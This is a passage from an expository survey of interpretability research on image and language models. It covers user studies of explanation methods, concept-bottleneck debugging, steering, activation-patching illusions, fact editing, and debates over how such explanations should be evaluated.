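The team also tested a method that ranks training images by their influence on a given prediction. If the network relies on the tag and you give the method a tagged X-ray, more tagged X-rays appear near the top of the ranking. But someone has to choose a tagged X-ray first. A common way to judge such rankings is by the share of top images that belong to the same class as the test image. This measure improved when the network was faulty, so an engineer who used it might trust the faulty network more.

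### Two hundred people, with and without a warning

For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned a random half of the groups about possible spurious features. Participants saw a dog breed classifier with one of three kinds of explanation, or with its predictions alone, and rated it on the same five-point scale as in 2020. The table gives the median ratings.

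| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and TCAV. Their median rating was 2, compared with 4 for people who had only the warning. People with only the warning rated the faulty network higher than the normal one, so the warning did not help by itself. Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to reject the faulty network conclusively.

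The ratings also allow a more favourable reading of the explanations. Even without a warning, participants with heat maps or TCAV rated the faulty network a point lower than the normal one, while participants without explanations gave both a 4. With TCAV, the gap was one point with or without a warning, so the warning may have made people stricter towards both networks without helping them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and a rating of 3 would not stop a company from deploying a faulty network anyway.

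### The concept that nobody tests

TCAV can miss a fault because each score covers only one concept, which a person has to choose. Suppose a network's score for "pre-puberty" is 2w + 5t, where w is the evidence from the wrist bones and t is 1 if the X-ray has a tag and 0 otherwise. The sensitivity to the wrist is 2 for every X-ray, so the TCAV score for "wrist" is 1. A normal network with the score 2w has the same sensitivity and TCAV score. The tag outweighs the wrist in the faulty network, but testing only the wrist concept would not reveal this.

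Testing more anatomical concepts would not help either. TCAV scores do not add up to a fixed total, so an engineer can't tell from them that a concept is missing. Adebayo and colleagues tested parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, including the wrist and several finger joints, and found no significant difference between the scores of faulty and normal networks. They also scored the tag, stripes and blur, but only because they had planted those features themselves. An engineer who didn't suspect these features would have had no reason to collect example pictures of them.

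Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, an automatic concept discovery method that groups similar picture segments and tests each group with TCAV. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried, and was ineffective for stripes and blur. They did not run the remaining steps to see which concepts would emerge. ACE might still find the tag, because it needs only enough similar segments to form a group, and a quarter of many pictures could provide them. It could not find blur this way, because a blurred background isn't an object that a segmentation algorithm can cut out.

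Methods that don't depend on segments have found faults nobody had planted, such as the garbage truck watermark and the "L" marker on hand X-rays. But SpRAy missed the coloured digits, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that a network has no faults.

With concept discovery, the engineer has to recognise the tag in a list rather than think of it. This is easier but still takes knowledge. In SHIFT, the people who judged the features already knew that gender was the likely fault. An engineer could easily mistake a group of blurred patches for a flaw in the explanation.

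### Turning marks into a repair

Some networks, called concept bottleneck models, have a built-in list of concepts. They first compute a score for each concept, and a simple final layer, usually a weighted sum, then predicts the label from these scores alone. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) let people mark the spurious concepts and used the marks to retrain the model. They studied two designs that need no concept labels.

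- Post-hoc CBM has concepts with written names, such as "lake" or "hooked beak". It gets their scores from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. A trained model uses about 10 to 30 of them.
- PIP-Net learns its concepts as recurring image patches. It uses about 100 to 200, and people judge each one by looking at example patches.

Deleting the marked concepts only requires setting their weights in the final layer to zero. Suppose a model predicts "waterbird" if 2 × lake + 0.5 × hooked beak − 1 is positive. A gull with a hooked beak on a lake scores 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Without "lake", its score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the model now classifies every bird as a landbird because it had relied so heavily on the lake that it gave the beak too little weight.

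Deleting concepts can also leave part of the fault, because the remaining concepts may carry information about the deleted ones. If CLIP scores "duck-like body" higher when a picture contains water, the model can still detect the water through that score. Ordinary retraining makes this worse. After users deleted concepts such as "forest" and "tree", a retrained Post-hoc CBM started using "bamboo" as evidence for landbirds, because the background still helped predict the label in the training pictures.

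Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training data as well, in three steps.

1. Label. Score every training picture for the marked concepts. If a user has marked "lake" and "forest", these scores indicate roughly which background each picture has, although nobody labelled the backgrounds.
2. Reweight. Make a copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, so that backgrounds no longer predict the class. Train a classifier to tell original pairs of concept scores and label from shuffled ones. If it gives a probability η that a picture's pair is shuffled, the picture gets an importance of u = η / (1 − η) in retraining.
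3. Augment. Choose pictures at random, favouring those of low importance, and add an unwanted concept to them without changing their labels. For PIP-Net, this means pasting in patches of the concept. For Post-hoc CBM, it means blending 75% of the picture with 25% of a generated image of the concept.

A waterbird on water is typical of the original data. If the classifier gives it η = 0.375, its importance is 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. A waterbird on land looks more like a shuffled pair, so its η might be 0.88, which would make its importance about 7. The augmentation might then paste bamboo into the picture of the waterbird on water.

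The table shows the average importance that one user's marks produced on Sagawa and colleagues' bird photographs. The last column, calculated from the numbers of pictures, shows the averages that exact knowledge of the backgrounds would give.

| Group | Training pictures | Average importance, CBDebug | Importance with exact backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
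| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Before reweighting, 5% of the waterbird pictures had land backgrounds. Multiplying each count by its importance raises that share to 39%, compared with 74% when the exact backgrounds are used. A handful of marks thus replaces many of the missing background labels, but not all, and weakens the link between water and waterbirds without removing it.

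### What six users achieved

Six computer science graduate students each used the system to mark concepts for both designs on two datasets, the bird photographs and MetaShift. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious feature. Enouen and Galhotra then repaired the models according to each student's marks. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, averaged over the six sessions.

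| Repair | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Delete marked concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Delete and retrain | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweight only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deleting concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but badly damaged Post-hoc CBM, which has fewer concepts to use. CBDebug improved accuracy on the worst group in all four cases, and the comparison with ordinary retraining shows that extra training does not explain the gains. An earlier method, ProtoPDebug, which penalises PIP-Net for responding to marked patches, produced no improvement. On the birds, reweighting alone did slightly better than CBDebug for Post-hoc CBM, but the difference is much smaller than the standard deviation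 between sessions, which was about 16 points. Even the repaired model classified only about half of its worst group correctly, no better than guessing between two classes.

One way to judge how much the students contributed is to compare CBDebug with methods that need no user and reweight the training pictures according to assumptions about how networks learn shortcuts. Enouen and Galhotra tested two such methods on PIP-Net. The better one reached 75.4% on birds and 56.0% on cats and dogs, achieving almost half of CBDebug's gain on the birds and nearly three quarters of its gain on the cats and dogs.

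The language model GPT-3.5 also did well when it replaced the students. Using its marks, CBDebug raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy to 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on cats and dogs, close to the students' results. On celebrity faces, where gender is spuriously correlated with hair colour, its marks raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Judging that "harbour" isn't part of a bird evidently takes no special expertise. Identifying a subtle medical artifact would be a harder test of what people can add.

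The students also had a lot of help. Their instructions explained the problem of spurious features with the example of wolves and snow, and said that some suspicious concepts had been deliberately included in Post-hoc CBM's list. The students were similar to the warned participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study, except that the students already had the suspicious concepts listed for them.

For PIP-Net, pairs of students agreed on 97.9% of their marks for the birds and 82.4% for the cats and dogs. For Post-hoc CBM, agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%, yet the average worst-group accuracy still rose. This could mean that any reasonable set of marks is enough, or that reweighting helps even when some marks are wrong. Marking the same number of concepts at random would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the study did not include this test.

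### Eight experts with sliders

Steering lets people act on an explanation faster, because they see the effect at once. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they debugged CLIP with a web tool called SemanticLens. Only one of the eight had used steering before.

The tool uses an SAE to split CLIP's activations into features. It ranks them by attribution, a feature's activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. For each feature, the user sees a short description and pictures that activate it strongly. A slider m between −1 and 1 changes the activation from a to a(1 + m), so −1 switches the feature off and 1 doubles it.

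Each expert worked on two faults. In one, text written on an object caused CLIP to misidentify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted CLIP's prediction towards a lower-status job. The experts first saw only the attributions and then got the sliders.

Seven of the eight experts recognised the problem with the text, and all eight recognised the gender bias. Everyone corrected the predictions in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts for text and 1.5 for gender. Most experts scanned the features' pictures and descriptions for something suspicious, and four of them started from the top of the attribution ranking. Seven used the sliders to switch off features they suspected. Two turned up features related to the right answer, such as bananas, to make CLIP answer "banana", and one of these two had switched off text features first. The researchers note that the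 tool may encourage people to switch features off, since it ranks features by their contribution to the wrong prediction.

The experts' reasons for trusting the explanations also changed. Before steering, two trusted them strongly because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how steering had affected the predictions, and one described a successful correction as "a proof for the hypothesis". Five experts, including that one, also mentioned limits on what the sliders could show. Steering always came second, so practice may explain part of the change.

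A corrected prediction doesn't show that the user found the fault, because the tool displayed the true label and users could keep moving sliders until the prediction matched it. One expert fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without identifying the fault or the responsible feature. Turning up "banana" doesn't test whether the written text caused the mistake, because it would push CLIP towards "banana" whatever had gone wrong. Even switching off a suspect feature may add little information beyond the ranking. If a feature has an activation of 3.3 and an attribution of 7.1, the gradient is about 2.15. As long as that gradient stays constant, setting the activation to zero must lower the output by exactly 7.1. This result confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that the feature's description is correct.

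The experts raised some of these concerns themselves. Three worried that changing one feature could affect others, and one of them proposed showing, next to each local correction, a score for its effect on the whole model. Two warned that strong steering could damage performance. Three pointed out that correcting single pictures doesn't show that a change will generalise, and one wanted to see results on a full test set before trusting the method. Another wanted a problem that people couldn't solve just by looking at the picture.

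Labarta and colleagues accept this last criticism. Both faults were easy to see and everyone succeeded, so they could not measure whether one tool works better than another. They also did not test the experts' corrections on other pictures, where switching off a feature for text or for women could have caused new mistakes.

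## What a successful change proves about the explanation

Whether a successful correction proves a hypothesis, as one of Labarta and colleagues' experts thought, depends on what the hypothesis means. An engineer who believes that a wolf classifier uses snow may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

### Four claims about one concept

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is too weak |
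|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about snow | A classifier detects snow in new photographs, including ones without its usual companions, such as fir trees | The classifier separates its own training photographs |
| The output responds to the snow direction | A step along the direction changes the wolf score more than equally long steps in other directions do | A step so large that it disrupts the network |
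| The network relied on snow before anyone changed it | Adding snow to photographs, or removing it, changes the original network's answers | Steering along a direction that may represent something else as well |
| Changing the network's use of snow repairs it | The network makes fewer mistakes on new photographs in which snow is misleading, and a control fine-tuning does not achieve the same | A lower sensitivity or a cleaner heat map |

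A network that relies on snow must have some information about it, but few other inferences from one row to another are reliable. In the sticking-plaster example, the classifier's direction detected plasters perfectly and steering along it raised the melanoma score, yet a real plaster had no effect on the network. Pahde and colleagues' VGG-16 network relied on the words they had planted, but four corrections failed to repair it. HINT improved visual question answering, but it would also have done so if given the wrong image regions.

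Most people who ask whether an explanation is right want to know whether the network relies on the concept it identifies. The most direct test is to change the input, as Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score does. When researchers can't insert the concept into an input, they change the activations or weights instead, and then have to rule out that their own change created the effect.

### Waking a dormant direction

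Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a direction can control the output of a network that was not using it. They study a kind of steering called activation patching, which moves one input's activations b to the position that another input's activations a have along a direction v:

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b)v

Suppose a layer has two activations, and later layers use only the second. The first is 1 for photographs with snow and −1 for those without, and the second is 0 for all of them. Someone proposes v = (0.71, 0.71) as the snow direction. A snowy photograph has activations (1, 0), so its position along v is 0.71. A snowless one has activations (−1, 0), so its position is −0.71. Patching the snowy photograph's position into the snowless one adds about 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1), which changes the snowless photograph's activations to (0,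 1).

The second activation is now 1, a value that no photograph had produced, and the wolf score changes as if the network had detected snow. But the score doesn't depend on the activation that detects snow; it depends on the second activation, which never carried any information about snow. The patch works because v combines a disconnected direction, (1, 0), with a dormant one, (0, 1). Copying both activations from the snowy photograph would expose the illusion, because the activations would become (1, 0) and the score would not change.

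The researchers found this pattern in a language model that had to complete sentences with whichever of two names had appeared only once. They used optimisation to find a direction in one layer that seemed to represent the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read, and the preference grew by 8% when they copied the layer's whole activation. A direction at another point in the network passed the same checks, with reductions of 140.7% for the full direction, 127.5% without the unreadable part and 123.6% for the whole activation (above 100%, the preference reverses). When the researchers replaced the original layer's weights with random numbers, optimisation found a direction with an even stronger effect than the first, illusory one.

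It is also possible that the layer really represents the order of the names, in two parts that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the same would then have to be true of almost every layer between two components that exchange this information.

### Random places that work as well

Beating a random baseline is good evidence for an explanation only if the comparison is fair. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, small units that carry information from one token to another. The earlier researchers had trained a classifier on each head's activations to separate true answers from false ones. They then chose the heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted those heads' activations along the difference between their averages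 for true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful.

Wang and Veitch first compared 16 heads chosen in this way with random sets of 16. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. But the same activations were used both to choose the heads and to compute the edits, so a head with a poor classifier was likely to get a poor edit too.

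The researchers therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location by training a small added vector to make true answers more likely than false ones. Editing the chosen heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the layers, but editing random heads often worked just as well. When the researchers edited 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had an accurate classifier.

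The experiment shows that changing a behaviour by editing one location is poor evidence that the behaviour resides there, and that researchers should put as much effort into optimising the baseline as into the edit they hope will outperform it. It does not show that the model lacks a representation of truth. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model writes.

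### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

If an explanation identifies where a network stores something, it should also indicate where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and located each fact with a method called Causal Tracing.

1. Give the model a prompt about the Space Needle, record its activations, and note the probability of "Seattle". In one example this was 0.923.
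2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but copy the recorded activations back in at a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

If it returned to 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.54. A large effect means that information about the fact passes through those layers.

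The team then edited 652 facts with ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. An edit that raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97 / 0.98 = 0.99. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

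These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The team's other experiments are more convincing because they left more variation for tracing to explain. They tested four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

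Hase and colleagues suggest that Causal Tracing shows where information travels, whereas editing depends on where a change can override that information. They also suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do. They don't conclude that Causal Tracing is wrong, but on this view a successful edit adds no evidence about where the fact was stored.

Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for the result. They show that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction of a layer's activations. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on later layers, the interventions lost almost all their effect, with scores below 0.001. ROME could therefore work by activating a dormant direction, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

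Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give a more optimistic reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that Causal Tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that it picks out the components that put a fact into words and misses the layers that look it up. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to detect an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only those layers in three language models so that the models would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, and compared the results with those of same-size edits elsewhere, including in randomly chosen components.

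The differences appeared in tests that did not repeat the training prompt. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else. Retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes brought back as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information about the other half after edits guided by Causal Tracing, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup layers. In some tasks, such as changing every basketball player's sport to golf, most choices of location did about equally well.

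Hase and colleagues mainly measured the probability of the new answer to the original prompt. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this test was so easy to pass that it couldn't distinguish good locations for an edit from bad ones. If so, an explanation can still guide editing, but only a test with new wording or retraining would show this.

### A fine-tuning test with controls

These experiments suggest what a sound test of a concept explanation needs. For example, an explanation might identify stripes as a concept that a tiger classifier should use more, and an engineer might fine-tune the network to do so.

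1. Write down a prediction before starting, such as "accuracy on tigers with swapped backgrounds will rise more than it does with an unrelated concept", and the result that would refute it.
2. Fine-tune the network towards stripes.
3. Run a control fine-tuning from the same starting weights, with the same number of pictures and training steps and the same settings, but with an unrelated concept.
4. If the training uses a concept direction, repeat it with random directions, and tune each one as carefully as the real one.
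5. Measure all the networks with a test that does not use the explanation, such as their accuracy on the swapped backgrounds.
6. Repeat every run with several random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training pictures.
7. Check other abilities for damage.

Suppose accuracy on swapped backgrounds is 50% before fine-tuning, 70% after concept fine-tuning and 66% after control fine-tuning. Concept fine-tuning raised accuracy by 20 points, but control fine-tuning raised it by 16 without stripes, so the engineer can credit only 4 points to the concept.

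Even those 4 points could be luck. Here are invented results for five seeds.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept fine-tuning | 68% | 73% | 69% | 71% | 69% | 70% |
| Control fine-tuning | 66% | 64% | 69% | 65% | 66% | 66% |

If the engineer had run only seed 2, they would have reported an effect of 9 points, and with only seed 3, no effect. The standard deviations are 2.0 and 1.9 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.0²/5 + 1.9²/5), or about 1.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. Stripes probably helped, but much less than the jump from 50% to 70% suggests.

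Comparing the stripes direction with random directions tests something slightly different, whether any direction would have worked as well. If the stripes direction were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random directions. This test can still be too easy to pass, because a random direction may lie where the activations hardly vary. A stricter test uses a direction for an unrelated concept, or one that a classifier learned from shuffled labels, as in Pfau and colleagues' test.

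The check for damage has to cover inputs that the change could plausibly affect. A network that now gives more weight to stripes might start labeling zebras as tigers, and a test on tigers alone would miss this. Taparia and colleagues reported neither a control nor an independent measure for their tiger experiment.

### Changing the explanation and nothing else

An independent measure is necessary because an explanation can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. *Fairwashing Explanations* (Anders et al., 2020) showed that a network can be trained to give a different explanation while making the same predictions.

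For example, suppose a network's score for "pre-puberty" is 2w + 5t, where w is the evidence from the wrist bones and t is the evidence from a hospital tag. In a heat map based on gradients, the tag accounts for 5/7, or 71%, of the total. One corner pixel is black in every X-ray in the collection, so its value c is always 0. Changing the weights so that the score becomes 2w + 5t + 100c leaves every score the same but reduces the tag's share of the heat map to 5/107, or about 5%. An engineer who judged the repair by the heat map would wrongly conclude that the network had almost stopped using the tag.

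A model's explanation can improve while its behaviour on real inputs stays the same, even when nobody intends to deceive. A training objective that penalises an explanation rewards any change in the weights that improves the explanation, including changes that don't affect this behaviour.

### When a correct explanation fails the test

Suppose a network holds two copies of its evidence for stripes, s₁ and s₂, and its zebra score is the larger of the two. Both are 3 for an ordinary zebra. An engineer who sets s₁ to 0 still gets a score of 3 and may conclude that the network does not use stripes, but setting both to 0 lowers the score to 0. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence of similar behaviour in large language models, where normally inactive components take over when researchers remove another. In the chest X-rays, the redundancy was in the images.

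A network can also relearn a concept, as one of Enouen and Galhotra's models did when it began using "bamboo" during retraining. The deletion failed as a repair, but the explanation was right about the background. Guo and colleagues' retraining test measures how easily a deleted fact returns.

If an edit meant to remove stripes leaves the zebra score unchanged, an engineer can train a fresh classifier on the edited network's activations. If the classifier still detects stripes easily, the edit did not remove them, and the unchanged score is weak evidence of whether the network relies on them. If the classifier finds nothing, the network may still represent stripes in a way that a linear classifier can't detect. In either case, testing the network on photographs of zebras with and without visible stripes can settle whether it relies on them, because this test doesn't require knowing where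 the network represents stripes.

### Comparing explanations with rewritten inputs

In text, people can often change the concept itself by rewriting a sentence. The CEBaB dataset starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews, which people rewrote to change the opinion on food, service, ambiance or noise, and has 15,089 texts in total. The effect of a concept on a network that predicts ratings is the network's output for the rewritten review minus its output for the original.

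An explanation method gets only the original review and a description of the change, such as "service from positive to negative", and has to predict how the change affects the network's output. Suppose that rewriting a review changes a network's probabilities for "good" and "bad" by −0.3 and +0.3, and the method predicts −0.1 and +0.1. The error is the distance between the actual and predicted changes, √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. As long as the rewriting changed nothing else, this tests reliance without requiring a concept direction.

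Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used rewritten reviews for training as well as testing. A causal proxy model is a copy of the original network, trained further on two tasks. The first is to match the original's outputs for ordinary reviews. The second is to predict the original's output for a rewritten review from the unrewritten review and a signal about the change. In one version, the signal is an extra token. In the other, the researchers reserve some of the copy's activations for each concept. To signal a change to "service", for example, they replace the activations reserved for it with those from another review that has the desired opinion of the service.

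For a network based on the language model BERT, the best earlier method had an average error of 0.74, and both versions of the proxy had 0.45. The proxies had the advantage of training on rewritten reviews, so Wu and colleagues also trained S-Learner on them. S-Learner is an older method that predicts the four opinions and calculates the rating from them, and its error only fell from 0.74 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from training on the effects of changes rather than from the extra data. This control is useful but not perfectly matched, because S-Learner works with only four opinions per review and may not have been able to learn much from additional examples.

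The proxy's accurate predictions are evidence of how the original network responds to service. But replacing the proxy's activations reserved for service does not reveal where the original stores that information, because training put it in those activations. Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using the proxy in place of the original, since the two rate reviews about equally well. The version with reserved activations also predicted its own responses, with an error of 0.38, better than it predicted the original's.

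### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge an explanation by the decisions it makes possible outside their own field, as well as by whether it is true. The paper defines an action as a decision that people would not have made without the explanation. It rates research on concreteness, which is how precisely the research describes an action, and validation, which is how well experiments support the action's value.

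The claim "Snow may affect the reliability of wolf classifiers" scores low on both concreteness and validation. "Penalise the sensitivity along this snow direction at layer 10, with λ = 1" is concrete but needs validation. The same instruction scores high on both if it comes with results on new photographs, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues object to research that compares explanation methods only with each other, and cite *AxBench*, where prompting outperformed such methods. They also want to know whether a finding holds for other models and whether acting on it leaves unrelated abilities intact. An explanation for a doctor or another user should be tested by whether it helps that person make better decisions.

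Orgad and colleagues argue that practical use provides evidence that a finding reflects the model and is not an artifact of the analysis. This is only partly right, because an action based on a false explanation can still succeed if it adds training pictures. Their other criteria could catch this error, since one is whether the identified component explains the behaviour better than alternatives do. The evidence for the explanation would then come from that comparison rather than from its usefulness.

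Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, put more weight on this kind of evidence. They want claims about a network's inner workings to be falsifiable (an experiment could prove them wrong), reproducible (repeated analyses give the same result) and predictive (they correctly predict behaviour on new kinds of input). The two papers are not independent, because Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez worked on both.

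Their main example is a translation model whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el" is active for every doctor. It may represent the profession, which would be a bias, or the person's gender, which would not. No sentence in the training data can distinguish these possibilities, but a sentence about a male teacher can. If the neuron is active for that sentence, it does not represent only doctors. Lee and colleagues add that many proposed features affect several behaviours, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, or share their effect with other features, as Wang and Veitch's five interchangeable heads do.

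Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods, and none meets all three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Maps of a model's attention | No | No | No |
| Classifiers trained on activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The grades are the researchers' judgements rather than experimental results. A single grade per method is also too coarse, because the same method can produce both vague and testable claims. For example, "this feature is about nature" is hard to refute, but a single test could refute the claim that "suppressing this feature will raise accuracy on wolves without snow by at least 5 points".

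The most serious objection to judging research by its usefulness is that nobody knows in advance which findings will become useful. Orgad and colleagues attribute this view to David Bau, who defends research driven by curiosity. They reply that they don't expect every project to lead to immediate action, and that exploratory work remains necessary. They want researchers to track what their findings make possible, and believe this will increase the field's impact. This demand is modest, but it could discourage exploratory work if journals and funders made it a requirement.

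Others believe that safety is the only goal that matters, and some worry that explanations that improve performance could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Orgad and colleagues prefer a standard that includes both safety and performance, but they don't say how to weigh a gain in one against a loss in the other.

A third group doubts that explanations can compete with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that explanations can do so, but answer that some methods already work, that comparisons with ordinary methods would reduce the doubts, and that the field is young. The field's youth is a reason for patience, but it is not evidence that the remaining methods will succeed.

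ROME is evidence for both sides of this debate. Orgad and colleagues list it among the successes because it grew out of an exploratory finding that certain layers act like a memory that stores facts under keys. But its inventors used Causal Tracing to choose which layers to edit, and Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not predict which layers the edits work in. Tracing did point to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The exploratory research helped produce a good editing tool, but the tool's success did not confirm all of the reasoning behind it.
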